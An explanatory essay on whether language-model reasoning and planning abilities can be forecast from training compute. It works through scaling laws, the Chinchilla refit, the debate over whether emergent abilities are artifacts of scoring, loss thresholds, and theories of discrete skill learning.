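# Can Reasoning and Planning Abilities in AI Be Forecast from Training Compute?

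## What would a forecast of reasoning from training compute look like?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. For large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, average error at predicting text falls along a smooth curve as compute increases, if the developer keeps the training method fixed. The developer can fit that curve to small models and estimate a large model's error before paying to train it.

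Most people who build, buy or regulate these systems want to know whether the next model will be able to work through a long mathematical argument or find a series of actions that gets a job done. A forecast of reasoning from training compute would start with the number of FLOP used in training and end with a claim about abilities like these. Getting from one to the other takes several steps, and people use "forecast" for claims that vary a good deal in difficulty.

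### Compute, loss and the scaling law

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it outputs a probability for every possible next token. In pre-training, the first and usually longest stage, the developer runs the model over a large body of text and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

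The cost of this is easy to estimate. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token when the model makes a prediction, which is 2 FLOP. Working out the adjustments costs about twice that, another 4. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, arrived in this way at about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, or

C ≈ 6 × N × D

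where C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. (In "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only part of the network for each token, N counts the active part.) The shortcut is a good one. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, compared it with an operation-by-operation count for six models and found that the two never differed by more than about 10%. The formula leaves out money, electricity and hours on a chip, however. Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, calls the quantity "logical compute" for this reason.

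Loss is the error that compute predicts. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next, averaged over the whole text and measured in nats. A loss of 2 nats means the model typically gave the right token a probability of e^-2, or about one in seven. A lower loss is better, but no predictor can reach zero because text is not entirely predictable.

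A scaling law is a formula that relates the loss (or a test score) to compute, model size or amount of data. Kaplan and colleagues trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss followed a power law in each of the three, which is a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes (Weng, 2026, *Scaling Laws, Carefully*). The exponents were much smaller than the 1 or 1/2 that, according to Epoch AI's *Scaling Laws Literature Review*, theorists had often expected for data. For compute, the exponent was 0.050, so the loss is proportional to C^-0.05, where C is compute. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the loss by about 11% (10^-0.05 is 0.89), and halving the loss takes about a million times (2^20) the compute.

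Kaplan and colleagues fitted their line to the whole loss, as if enough training could remove all of it. Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained over 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters, put in a floor:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because the text itself is unpredictable. A/N^a is the penalty for a finite model, and B/D^b is the penalty for finite training. The reported values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

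Those constants turned out to be wrong, though the form of the law survived. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of a published figure and fitted the formula again. They got

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

The original team later confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early. The old constants imply that the best use of a budget is about 70 training tokens per parameter, while the new ones imply about 20, which agrees with the team's two other methods and with the model it built.

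That model was Chinchilla, and it shows why compute alone does not determine the loss. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to spend extra compute mostly on larger models, with about 5 times the parameters and 2 times the data for each tenfold increase. Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. They traced part of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule (the plan by which training adjustments shrink over time), which the earlier team had not matched to the length of each run. To test their advice, they trained Chinchilla with about the same compute as an existing model, Gopher, but with 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and 1.4 trillion training tokens instead of 300 billion. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) made up of multiple-choice exam questions. That was more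 than 7 points above Gopher. The corrected formula gives a loss of 2.000 for Gopher and 1.974 for Chinchilla, so a difference of just over 1% in loss accompanied a noticeable difference in score.

The floor matters a great deal for extrapolation. With the corrected constants and the best split between parameters and data, the reducible loss (the part above the floor E) falls as C^-0.18, so ten times the compute removes about a third of it. At 10^19 FLOP, well within the range that Kaplan and colleagues studied, this lowers the total loss by about 13%, close to their 11%. At Chinchilla's budget, where most of the remaining loss is floor, it lowers the total by less than 3%. So two formulas that nearly agree on small models part company on large ones. For the 70-billion-parameter model with 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.930, against Chinchilla's 1.974, for almost eleven times the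 compute. (Both figures stretch the fit, since the runs behind it used at most about 500 billion tokens.)

There is also no theory that predicts how far the line extends. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?*, a 2025 paper that splits the loss into components, lists the reason for the power law as an open question. Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* proposes that the power law comes partly from interference between the many features that a network must pack into a limited width. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, treats a scaling law as a local empirical model whose slope can change from one regime to another. Kaplan and colleagues expected their law to fail at or before about 10^4 petaflop/s-days, or 9 × 10^23 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. The 15-trillion-token example uses about seven times that much compute.

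### Reasoning, planning and the rest of training

The scaling law describes a base model, which has only been pre-trained. Everything after that is post-training, which includes imitation of worked answers and reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model attempts a task and a reward strengthens whatever led to success, for example when a program confirms the answer to a maths problem. *The sample efficiency black hole*, an essay on AI training data, likens RL to manufacturing data, in which the developer uses compute and a checker to find good attempts, then trains the model to predict them. This works only if the model already had some chance of producing a correct attempt. The 6ND estimate for pre-training excludes the compute used in post-training, and the gains from RL need a separate curve.

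Models also use compute to answer questions, which is called inference compute. A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that the model writes before its final answer, and each step becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next. Writing a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, so a 70-billion-parameter model that writes a 10,000-token chain of thought uses about 1.4 × 10^15 FLOP on one question. A user can also use inference compute to sample several answers to the same problem. Pass@N is the share of problems for which at least one of N sampled answers is correct. The lecture notes *Scaling Laws* report that this share grows roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of attempts. A model with fixed training compute can therefore have many scores on the same benchmark, depending on how much inference compute it uses.

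Multi-step reasoning means solving a problem whose answer depends on several intermediate results. Researchers mostly measure it with mathematics problems. An easy one is a school word problem that asks how many pens a shop can still sell if it buys 12 boxes of 8, sells 70 and finds that 5 of the rest are broken. A hard one comes from a contest such as the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, where a correct solution may need a dozen steps and one mistake makes the answer wrong. Usually only the final number is scored, so a model that remembers the answer gets the same mark as a model that derives it.

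Planning means choosing a sequence of actions to get from a given state to a goal. The classic test is Blocksworld, in which the model has to turn one arrangement of stacked blocks into another by moving one uncovered block at a time. A program can check that every move is legal and that the last one reaches the goal. Other tests give the model software and a task to complete. Some researchers summarize the results as a time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Planning overlaps with reasoning, but it also requires tracking how each action changes the situation, and an early move can make the goal harder to reach many moves later.

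### From compute to useful ability

A forecast of reasoning from compute runs through a chain: compute to loss, loss to test score, test score to useful ability.

The link from compute to loss is the strongest of these, but it depends on the text and on the split between parameters and data, as Gopher and Chinchilla show. Kaplan and colleagues noted that some of their constants depend on how text is divided into tokens and so have no fundamental meaning, which makes it risky to compare raw losses from different developers. They also found that a model's loss on other kinds of text improved in step with its loss on text like its training data, with a roughly constant gap. That is encouraging, but it concerns predicting text rather than solving problems.

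Predicting a test score from loss is harder than predicting loss from compute. Loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens in ordinary text (the second half of a common phrase, the closing bracket) require no reasoning. Take a fall in loss of 0.04 nats, about what the corrected formula gives between Chinchilla and the 15-trillion-token model. If the gain were spread evenly, the right token would become 4% more probable everywhere, and a reader might not notice the difference. If the same average gain came entirely from the one token in a hundred that carries a step of an argument, the loss on those tokens would drop by 4 nats, and the right token would become about 55 times more probable there. Kaplan and colleagues saw this problem from the start and listed whether lower loss improves results on relevant language tasks as a question for further research. Researchers who still want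 to forecast a score first predict loss from compute, then use a separately fitted curve to predict the score from loss. That second curve can't be fitted to results from small models if they all lack the ability and only the large model has it, a pattern that researchers since 2022 have called an emergent ability.

The score may also not reflect the ability. The training text may have included the test questions or near copies of them. A benchmark of problems with short, checkable answers doesn't test deciding what the problem is. Post-training or more inference compute can also raise a score without more pre-training compute. When that happens, a forecast based only on pre-training compute will be too low, even if its first two links are sound.

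### Four forecasts

How much these problems matter depends on what is being forecast. The most modest forecast is of the next model's score when the recipe stays the same. The developer keeps the architecture, data mix and post-training fixed, trains a series of small models, and extrapolates from their scores. Chinchilla was a forecast of nearly this kind, though it predicted loss. The team fitted its scaling laws to models of up to 16 billion parameters, then relied on them to train a 70-billion-parameter model. Errors come from the fitted curve and the length of the extrapolation, and the developer learns within months whether the forecast was right.

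A forecast can also predict the best score that anyone can reach with a given budget. This is the capability boundary, the score that only the best few per cent of models with a given training compute exceed. Such a forecast can't assume a fixed training recipe, because anyone in the field may find a better one. Before 2022, someone who used Gopher's score to estimate the boundary at its budget would have set it too low, because researchers had yet to discover a better way to divide the same compute between model size and training data. A forecast of the boundary therefore needs either a view of future research as well as a curve, or a date after which it is not meant to apply.

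A forecast could also predict the scale at which an absent ability will appear. If every model so far scores zero on ten-move Blocksworld puzzles, the ability might appear with the next tenfold increase in compute or never, and the scores can't distinguish the two. The forecaster has to find a finer measurement that changes before the score does, such as the probability the model gives to the right move or its success rate over thousands of attempts, and then argue that this measurement predicts the score.

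The hardest thing to forecast is which abilities will appear, because the forecaster must name an ability before there is a benchmark for it. Kaplan and colleagues compared this to economic growth, where total output rises smoothly but the curve doesn't show which technologies will be behind it. An economist in 1960 could have forecast national income fairly well for the next thirty years without predicting the personal computer.

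## Do multi-step abilities appear suddenly as models grow?

On some tests, language models score no better than chance until they reach a certain size, and then they do well. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of such cases. It defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and most researchers have used that definition since. If reasoning usually appears this way, forecasts based on small models will be unreliable. A year later, three researchers at Stanford University argued that the sudden jumps came from how people had scored the answers.

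### The 2022 claim

Most of the cases are tasks in a few-shot prompt, which shows the model a few solved examples and then a new question, without any further training. Wei and colleagues also counted techniques. They call chain-of-thought prompting emergent, for instance, because it gave small models no advantage over answering at once and helped only large ones. The list includes these thresholds, which come from GPT-3 (OpenAI's model of 2020) and from LaMDA and PaLM (both Google's):

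| Ability | Model family | Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-digit addition, gain from writing out the steps | LaMDA | 8.9 × 10^19 | 40 million |
| 3-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10^22 | 13 billion |
| Maths word problems, gain from chain of thought | LaMDA | 1.3 × 10^23 | 68 billion |
| StrategyQA (yes/no questions that combine several facts), gain from chain of thought | PaLM | 2.9 × 10^23 | 62 billion |
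| 4- to 5-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 175 billion |
| Word in Context (does a word mean the same in two sentences?) | PaLM | 2.5 × 10^24 | 540 billion |

For the prompted tasks, these figures mark the point where a score first rises above the floor, which can be far below mastery. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives the accuracy on three-digit addition as 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion.

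The thresholds also depend as much on the model as on the task. On one arithmetic benchmark, GPT-3 rose above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP and LaMDA only at 10^23. Wei and colleagues found 14 tasks on which the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models performed near chance while a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters and less training compute did better. They suspected that better data and a different way of encoding digits explained the difference, and they expected thresholds to fall as training improved. The parameter column is now an especially poor guide to scale. In 2022 developers mostly increased parameters and compute together, so either could be used to measure scale. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, puts the training compute of Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B at 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, which is more than GPT-3 used, although Qwen3-1.7B is about a hundredth of GPT-3's size.

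Wei and colleagues argued that no one could have predicted these abilities from small models, because scores at chance level show no trend to extend. Such scores can also mislead people, as happened with the Word in Context test. GPT-3, trained with 3 × 10^23 FLOP, scored at chance, and its developers suspected that the architecture or training objective was the cause. They suggested trying a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later scored above chance without any such change, using about eight times the compute.

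### One step and ten steps

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that most of these jumps come from all-or-nothing marking. Suppose an answer takes n steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, and the marker gives credit only if every step is right. Then

P(whole answer right) = p × p × … × p = p^n

For a ten-step task, values of p of 0.5, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99 give success rates of 0.1%, 11%, 35%, 60% and 90%. A model that improves from 0.5 to 0.8 has become much better at single steps, but its success rate on the whole task rises by only about 11 points. Improving from 0.8 to 0.99 raises it by about 80 points.

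If each step is one token, predicted correctly with probability p, the loss per token is −ln p. The chance of getting all n steps right is then p^n = e^(−n × loss), so a smooth fall in loss can produce a sharp rise in accuracy. Schaeffer and colleagues assumed, for illustration, that the loss follows a power law in the number of parameters. They compared accuracy with token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be added, deleted or changed to correct the answer. The expected distance is roughly n(1 − p), which falls in proportion to the error rate, so the jump disappears.

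Multiplying per-step success rates alone produces a steep curve, not a sudden jump. Suppose every tenfold increase in compute halves the loss per step, starting from a per-step success rate of p = 0.5. The success rate on a ten-step task then rises from 0.1% to 3%, 18%, 42% and 65% over four tenfold increases. This rise is more likely to look sudden when the test is short and few models are tested. On a 50-question test, a model with a true success rate of 0.1% will score zero about 95% of the time, and one with a rate of 3% will do so about one time in five. The four GPT-3 models that Schaeffer and colleagues could query had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, which leaves a 26-fold gap between the two largest, where the scores rise.

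The addition scores from the survey allow a rough check of the formula. If it holds and the loss per step follows a power law, then −ln(accuracy) should follow one too, whatever the number of steps. This value is 4.6 at 1% accuracy and 2.5 at 8%. Extending the power law through those two points to 175 billion parameters gives 0.34, or an accuracy of just over 70%, and the model scored 80%. The fit is poor because it uses only two rounded scores (if the smallest model had scored 1.5%, the prediction would be 63%), and it was made after the result was known. Still, the jump from 8% to 80% is about the size that the formula predicts.

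In more careful tests, Schaeffer and colleagues had the GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, then scored the same outputs by both accuracy and edit distance. Accuracy jumped on the longer answers, while edit distance improved gradually. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, they found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, exact string match and multiple-choice grade. The strength of this evidence depends on how many of all the tasks use those two rules. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice questions disappeared under a score based on the probability of the right option. Finally, they deliberately produced jumps in small image models, for example by counting an image as reconstructed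 only when the error fell below a cutoff.

The paper also raises the possibility that some jumps are due to chance. With at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, someone who searches every combination will probably find a few. The paper puts the number of combinations at around a million, but its own figures multiply to 88,000, which is still enough for the argument to hold.

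In an article from Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, Schaeffer said that "the mirage of emergent abilities only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric." The paper makes a weaker claim, that some reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages. Its limitations section states that it does not claim language models cannot have emergent abilities.

### What the formula assumes

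The formula p^n holds only if all steps are equally hard, errors are independent and the model never goes back to repair a mistake. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not independent, that the error rate is not constant and that one of their approximations is rough. They keep the formula because its curves resemble the published ones, but the forecast can change if any of the three assumptions fails.

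Errors may cluster in certain problems. A model might get 80% of steps right because it gets every step right in 80% of problems and none right in the rest. It would then score 80% on ten-step problems, instead of the 11% expected if errors were independent, and its score would rise as smoothly as its step accuracy.

Steps may differ in difficulty. If a model's accuracy is 0.99 on nine steps and 0.1 on the tenth, its average is 0.90. Raising that average to the tenth power gives a score of 35%, but the product of the actual accuracies is 9%. If accuracy on the hard step then improves from 0.1 to 0.99, the whole score rises from 9% to 90%. The jump in that one step explains the rise without any accumulation of errors.

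A model may also check its work. If p is 0.9 and the model catches half of its errors and retries those steps once, the effective p is 0.945 and the ten-step score is 57% instead of 35%. If only larger models check their work, their scores would rise faster than the formula predicts. This matters more for recent models, which write long chains of thought, than for GPT-3 writing out the digits of a sum.

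The formula also applies to chain of thought. If a model gets 10% of word problems right when it answers at once, writing out ten steps will improve its score only if p^10 is above 0.1, which requires a per-step accuracy p above roughly 0.79. Writing out the steps lowers the score until p reaches that value, so a smooth rise in p could produce the threshold that Wei and colleagues saw.

Multiple-choice questions need a different explanation because the answer is a single letter. A model gets full credit if it gives the right option the highest probability, and no credit otherwise. With two options, a rise from 0.30 to 0.49 in the probability of the right one leaves the score at zero, and a further rise to 0.51 brings full credit. This explains a sudden jump on one question. For the score on a whole test to jump, many questions have to pass that threshold at about the same model size, and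 the scoring rule doesn't explain why they would.

### A Korean benchmark with the steps marked

Testing whether errors accumulate requires a record of where each answer went wrong. Son, Ko and Choi (2025) built a test that provides this in *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage*. A program generates the questions and their step-by-step solutions from templates. The test has two halves of 50 questions each. In the Date half, the model must start from a Korean holiday, shift the date by a phrase such as "the day before yesterday" and then by some number of days, and give the result in the lunar calendar, which takes five steps. In the Zodiac half, it must infer someone's age from university years and forms of address, then name the animal of the birth year, in up to seven steps. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, marked the first step at which each answer failed.

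Son and colleagues plotted the final scores of 19 models against training compute and found that scores stayed near zero and then surged, which looks like a textbook case of emergence. They then fitted a straight line to the results at each Zodiac step, leaving out the five best models. The lines predicted the accuracy of those five well at every intermediate step but failed at the last one. The last step is a simple division, which hardly seems like a new ability, so they proposed that errors had accumulated over the steps.

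They put the surge at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and their own rule (6 × parameters × tokens) doesn't give that figure. In their account, the surge comes between EXAONE-3.5-32B, from the Korean company LG, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives 18 trillion training tokens, so the compute for the 14-billion-parameter model is

6 × (1.4 × 10^10) × (1.8 × 10^13) ≈ 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP,

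about 13 times less. Nor is it much of a surge at that point, as the average score goes from 1% to 8%. The larger gains come with other models, and compute does not put them in order. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, at about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, averages 12%. DeepSeek-V3 averages 23% with about a eleventh of the compute, 3.3 × 10^24. Llama does not officially support Korean, which may be part of the reason.

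The explanation by accumulated errors has problems too. The published table gives the share of answers still correct after each step, so we can calculate how many of the answers that were correct before the last step stayed correct after it. On the Date questions, EXAONE-3.5-32B kept none of 8 and Qwen2.5-32B none of 14, while DeepSeek-V3 kept 16 of 20 and GPT-4o 14 of 20. On the Zodiac questions, EXAONE-3.5-32B kept 1 of 11, Qwen2.5-72B 10 of 14 and GPT-4o 16 of 16. If errors were merely accumulating, the last step would cause about as many errors as any other. Instead, most models could hardly do the conversion to the lunar calendar, and a few could do it most of the time. This looks like the case of one hard step, where ability on the step itself jumps.

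I would not put much weight on the numbers, but the direction is the opposite of the one in the title.

The counts are small, and since every wrong answer must contain an error at some step, the judge may have attributed to the last step mistakes that it missed earlier. The regression is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the final scores of the five best models will almost certainly be above a line fitted to the rest.

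### Jumps that remain under partial credit

Wei and colleagues had considered the scoring explanation in 2022 and called it "at best an incomplete explanation", because many of their cases were classification tasks, which don't require long answers. They also found that, on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answers improved even among small models whose scores stayed flat. This was hidden progress of the kind that Schaeffer and colleagues later described, but Wei and colleagues could not use the loss to predict the scale at which scores would start to rise.

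Wei replied to the critics in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* (2023), pointing to tasks where giving partial credit does not remove the sudden jump. On transliteration from the phonetic alphabet, for example, the loss itself has a large kink. He also showed curves on which performance gets worse over several model sizes and then rises sharply. Rising per-step accuracy p cannot explain the initial decline, because p^n rises whenever p does.

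Some of the other evidence on this side is weaker. Berti and colleagues cite a jump in French-to-English translation under BLEU, a score based on the short runs of words that a translation shares with a reference. But Schaeffer and colleagues show in an appendix that BLEU is itself a sharp metric. A perfect three-word translation can score zero because it contains no run of four words. Berti and colleagues argue more convincingly that edit distance can give partial credit to answers that are far off. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, and a model that answers 2724 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. Partial credit may therefore rise smoothly without measuring arithmetic.

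Measuring the probability a model assigns to the right answer gives more direct evidence than scoring its answers. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found that in small models this probability can rise sharply within a short stretch of training, at a time that varies from one training run to the next. The choice of metric can't explain this jump, although it occurs during training rather than between model sizes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that metrics account for some of the reported cases but not all.

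By contrast, a much larger study by Sun and Wang, which Berti and colleagues describe, found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. It covered 1,186 models on six of them and 4,569 models on the six harder ones. However, it pooled models from many developers. If each model family jumps at a different size, the average over all of them will rise gradually, so the study is weak evidence about what a single developer would see.

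The prompt can matter as much as the metric. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends checking both, along with question difficulty and the model's internal mechanism, before calling an ability emergent. In one experiment that Berti and colleagues review, four model families showed almost no emergent abilities on 22 tasks once the researchers removed the solved examples from the prompt. Those models are old, but the result suggests that some of the jumps were in the ability to learn from examples rather than in 22 separate skills.

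### Does it matter if the cause is smooth?

In Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), computer scientist Boaz Barak gives the analogy of an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. The height of the jump grows steadily with training, while the chance of clearing the hurdle, an equally correct measurement, stays near zero for a long time and then climbs quickly.

Users of language models mostly need the whole answer to be right. In Wei's example, a user who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and partial credit for 37 is no use to them. The same goes for a proof with one false step or a program that doesn't run. Barak accepts that changing the metric removes many of the jumps, but he argues that not all emergence is a mirage, because reasoning tasks require a model to get many things right in a row.

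So the scoring explanation leaves the 2022 definition largely intact, because a smooth rise in p still produces small models that fail a ten-step task and large ones that succeed. The explanation does challenge the claim that nobody could have predicted the change. Wei agrees that a smooth substitute measure would be very valuable if it predicted the score people care about, but in 2023 he had seen no substantial evidence that one could.

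Even where p^n holds, forecasts are sensitive to small errors in p. If a forecaster expects p to be 0.95, give or take 0.02, the ten-step score could be anywhere from 48% to 74%. For a hundred steps, the range runs from under 0.1% to almost 5%, a factor of more than sixty. Small gains in reliability also let a model complete much longer tasks. A model with p = 0.9 has even odds of completing about 7 steps, and one with p = 0.99 about 69.

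All of this assumes that the forecaster knows the steps. For the school problem about pens, anyone can list them (multiply, subtract, subtract again) and test small models on each. Barak's strongest objection is that for many real tasks we don't know how to divide the work into simpler, predictable parts, especially before anyone has solved the task. A developer might then predict a model's loss exactly and still not know which problems it will solve that were beyond a model with a tenth of the compute.

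## Why might an ability jump while the training loss falls smoothly?

The scoring explanation assumes that a model's accuracy on each step improves smoothly, but that accuracy could also jump. The jump would barely affect the training loss, which averages over a very large number of predictions. Researchers have proposed several ways this could happen, and some would give forecasters much more warning than others.

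### Loss thresholds

Some abilities may appear only once the loss falls below a certain value. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. The three main models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and were each trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens. The team saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens and tested the copies on twelve benchmarks.

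On eight benchmarks, scores rose from the start as the loss fell, but on the other four they stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2. Two of these four, MMLU and its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, consist of exam questions. The other two are GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that the models answered with a chain of thought, and a Chinese translation of it. Models of all three sizes followed the same curve, so a small model trained for a long time began to beat chance at the same loss as a large one trained more briefly. Scores rose gradually after the threshold, so the change was more a bend in the curve than a jump.

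To test the scoring explanation, Du and colleagues rescored the two exam benchmarks by the probability the model gave to the right option. The bend stayed at about the same loss. They also used the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities over all four options. It improved before the threshold, but only towards 0.75, the score of a model that gives each option a probability of 25%. The models were becoming less confident in wrong answers without learning the right ones. The team did not rescore the maths problems this way, so the scoring explanation remains open for the benchmarks where an answer depends on several steps, which are the most relevant to reasoning and planning.

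Once one model has passed the threshold, a developer can use a scaling law to work out when a model of another size will reach it. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, cite further evidence that models with the same loss have the same abilities if the pre-training data stays fixed. But someone has to train a model past the threshold first. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models, on up to 500 billion tokens, and all of them scored close to chance on the four benchmarks, so their scores gave no sign of the threshold at a loss of 2.2. A developer using different training text also can't rely on that number.

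### Many small skills

Du and colleagues don't explain why a threshold exists. One explanation comes from Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, who suppose that a network's knowledge consists of many small, indivisible skills, which they call quanta. A skill might be recalling a fact or continuing a sequence of numbers. The model either has it or doesn't, and training adds skills in order of how often they help to predict the text. The last assumption is that these frequencies follow a power law. If k is a skill's rank, with k = 1 the most useful, then the share of predictions that need it is

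p_k ∝ 1/k^(α+1)

where α is a positive constant. Suppose each prediction depends on one skill, and learning the skill lowers the loss on those predictions by a fixed amount. A model that has learned the first n skills still pays the penalty for all the others, so its reducible loss is proportional to the sum of p_k over every k above n. That sum is roughly proportional to 1/n^α, which is a power law. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to model size, and the loss follows a power law in model size too.

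The steps don't show in the total loss because each one is so small. When a model has learned n skills, learning the next removes about α/n of its reducible loss. Michaud and colleagues measured α at 0.083 on Pythia, a family of language models from the research group EleutherAI. A model with 1,000 skills would therefore lose about one part in 12,000 of its reducible loss when it learned another, too little to see on a loss curve. The loss on the predictions that need the new skill would still fall by its full amount.

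Suppose a task needs five skills, with ranks 10, 40, 200, 1,000 and 5,000. (Michaud and colleagues don't work through this case, but it follows from their assumptions.) A model with 1,000 skills has four of the five and fails every time. To learn the fifth and rarest, it needs 5 times the parameters and, by their rule for data, about 5.7 times the training text, so almost 30 times the compute. Over that range the reducible loss falls smoothly by about 12%, while the score stays at zero until the model learns the fifth skill.

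Michaud and colleagues showed that learning can work this way in an artificial problem. They trained small networks to compute a parity, which is whether the number of ones among certain bits in a string is odd or even. The task had 500 versions, each with its own three bits to check, and some versions came up far more often than others. The loss on each version stayed flat and then dropped, but the average loss over all versions followed a power law. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) repeated this with 64 parity tasks and found that the fall in the average loss was 22.6 times as wide as the typical fall on a single task.

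The evidence from real language models is much weaker. Michaud and colleagues followed individual tokens across Pythia models of different sizes and found that the loss on some tokens dropped at one particular size, but on most it improved at several sizes. That could mean that most predictions draw on many skills, or that there are no discrete skills to find. They also grouped 10,000 tokens by which parameters each would change during training, hoping that each group would correspond to a skill. Group size fell with rank as a power law with an exponent of about −1.24, where the theory predicts −1.08. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the theory but also with many others. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

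*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model predicts the exponent for model size well but usually underestimates how fast the loss falls with training steps. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives the power law of subtasks from a model of the data, but in its theory networks learn the subtasks gradually and in parallel. If that is right, the power law would still explain why the loss falls smoothly, but networks would not learn each subtask in a sudden jump.

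Michaud and colleagues suggest that a developer could use the quantization model to forecast when an ability will jump, by estimating how often the ability would help predict the training text. Nobody has a reliable way to measure this frequency, though, and the forecast is sensitive to it. If the ability helps half as often as estimated, the language model needs twice the data and about 1.9 times the parameters, so the jump comes at nearly four times the expected compute.

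Minniti and colleagues argue that the time to learn a skill is proportional to its difficulty divided by its frequency, where the difficulty depends on what the network has already learned. For instance, computing x^8 directly is hard, but a network that can already square a number only has to do so three times. By this rule, a skill needed in 0.2% of examples will be learned before one needed in 1% if the more common skill is ten times harder. In their 64 tasks, which were about equally hard, the more frequent ones tended to be learned first (a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and time of learning). For real skills, a forecaster would need to know the difficulty as well as the frequency.

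Measurements inside the network may show progress before the ability jumps. In experiments on parity that Boaz Barak describes on the blog Windows on Theory, the weights on the relevant bits had been growing more gradually before the error and the loss dropped abruptly. But the researchers knew which weights to track because they had chosen the relevant bits themselves.

### Skills that need other skills

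The example with five skills assumed that a model with all five can use them together, which isn't obvious. With 1,000 basic skills there are about 8 trillion possible sets of five, almost six times the number of tokens in Chinchilla's training text, so a model can't have been trained on every combination.

*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) gives a theoretical reason to expect that abilities won't need to jump. It treats each piece of text as a test of several skills at once and relates the loss to competence on those skills. As Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) summarize the result in *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, a lower loss implies improvement on both single skills and combinations of them, with competence emerging at the same rate on both. Progress on single skills would then help forecast progress on combinations. *An Information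 Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) instead links skills in a graph and counts a combined task as solved only when a path connects every pair of skills it needs. In this theory, combined skills appear suddenly as models grow. The two theories start from similar pictures of language but predict different curves, so experiments have to settle the question.

*On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) reports the most controlled experiment, in which small networks learned a composite task only when they also trained on its parts. The parts were four parity tasks of 4 bits each, and the composite was the parity of all 16 bits. The networks learned the four parts first. Out of 40 networks that differed only in their random starting point, 27 went on to learn the composite, most of them within 200 million examples. When the team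 trained networks on the composite alone, none of 40 learned it, even after 2 billion examples. The team calls the task fairly contrived and says it is unclear how strong the effect is elsewhere.

Real language models also tend to learn simple tasks before the composites built from them, but less consistently. Liu and colleagues wrote 53 simple tasks, such as turning a word into capitals or a verb into its "-ing" form, and 38 composites that chain them together. They tested copies saved during the training of models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. In 54 of 76 cases, the composite reached the accuracy threshold no earlier than its parts. It came before one part in 19 cases and before both in 3. Ties counted as support for the expected order, and the saved copies were about 20 billion tokens apart, so the true lag could be short.

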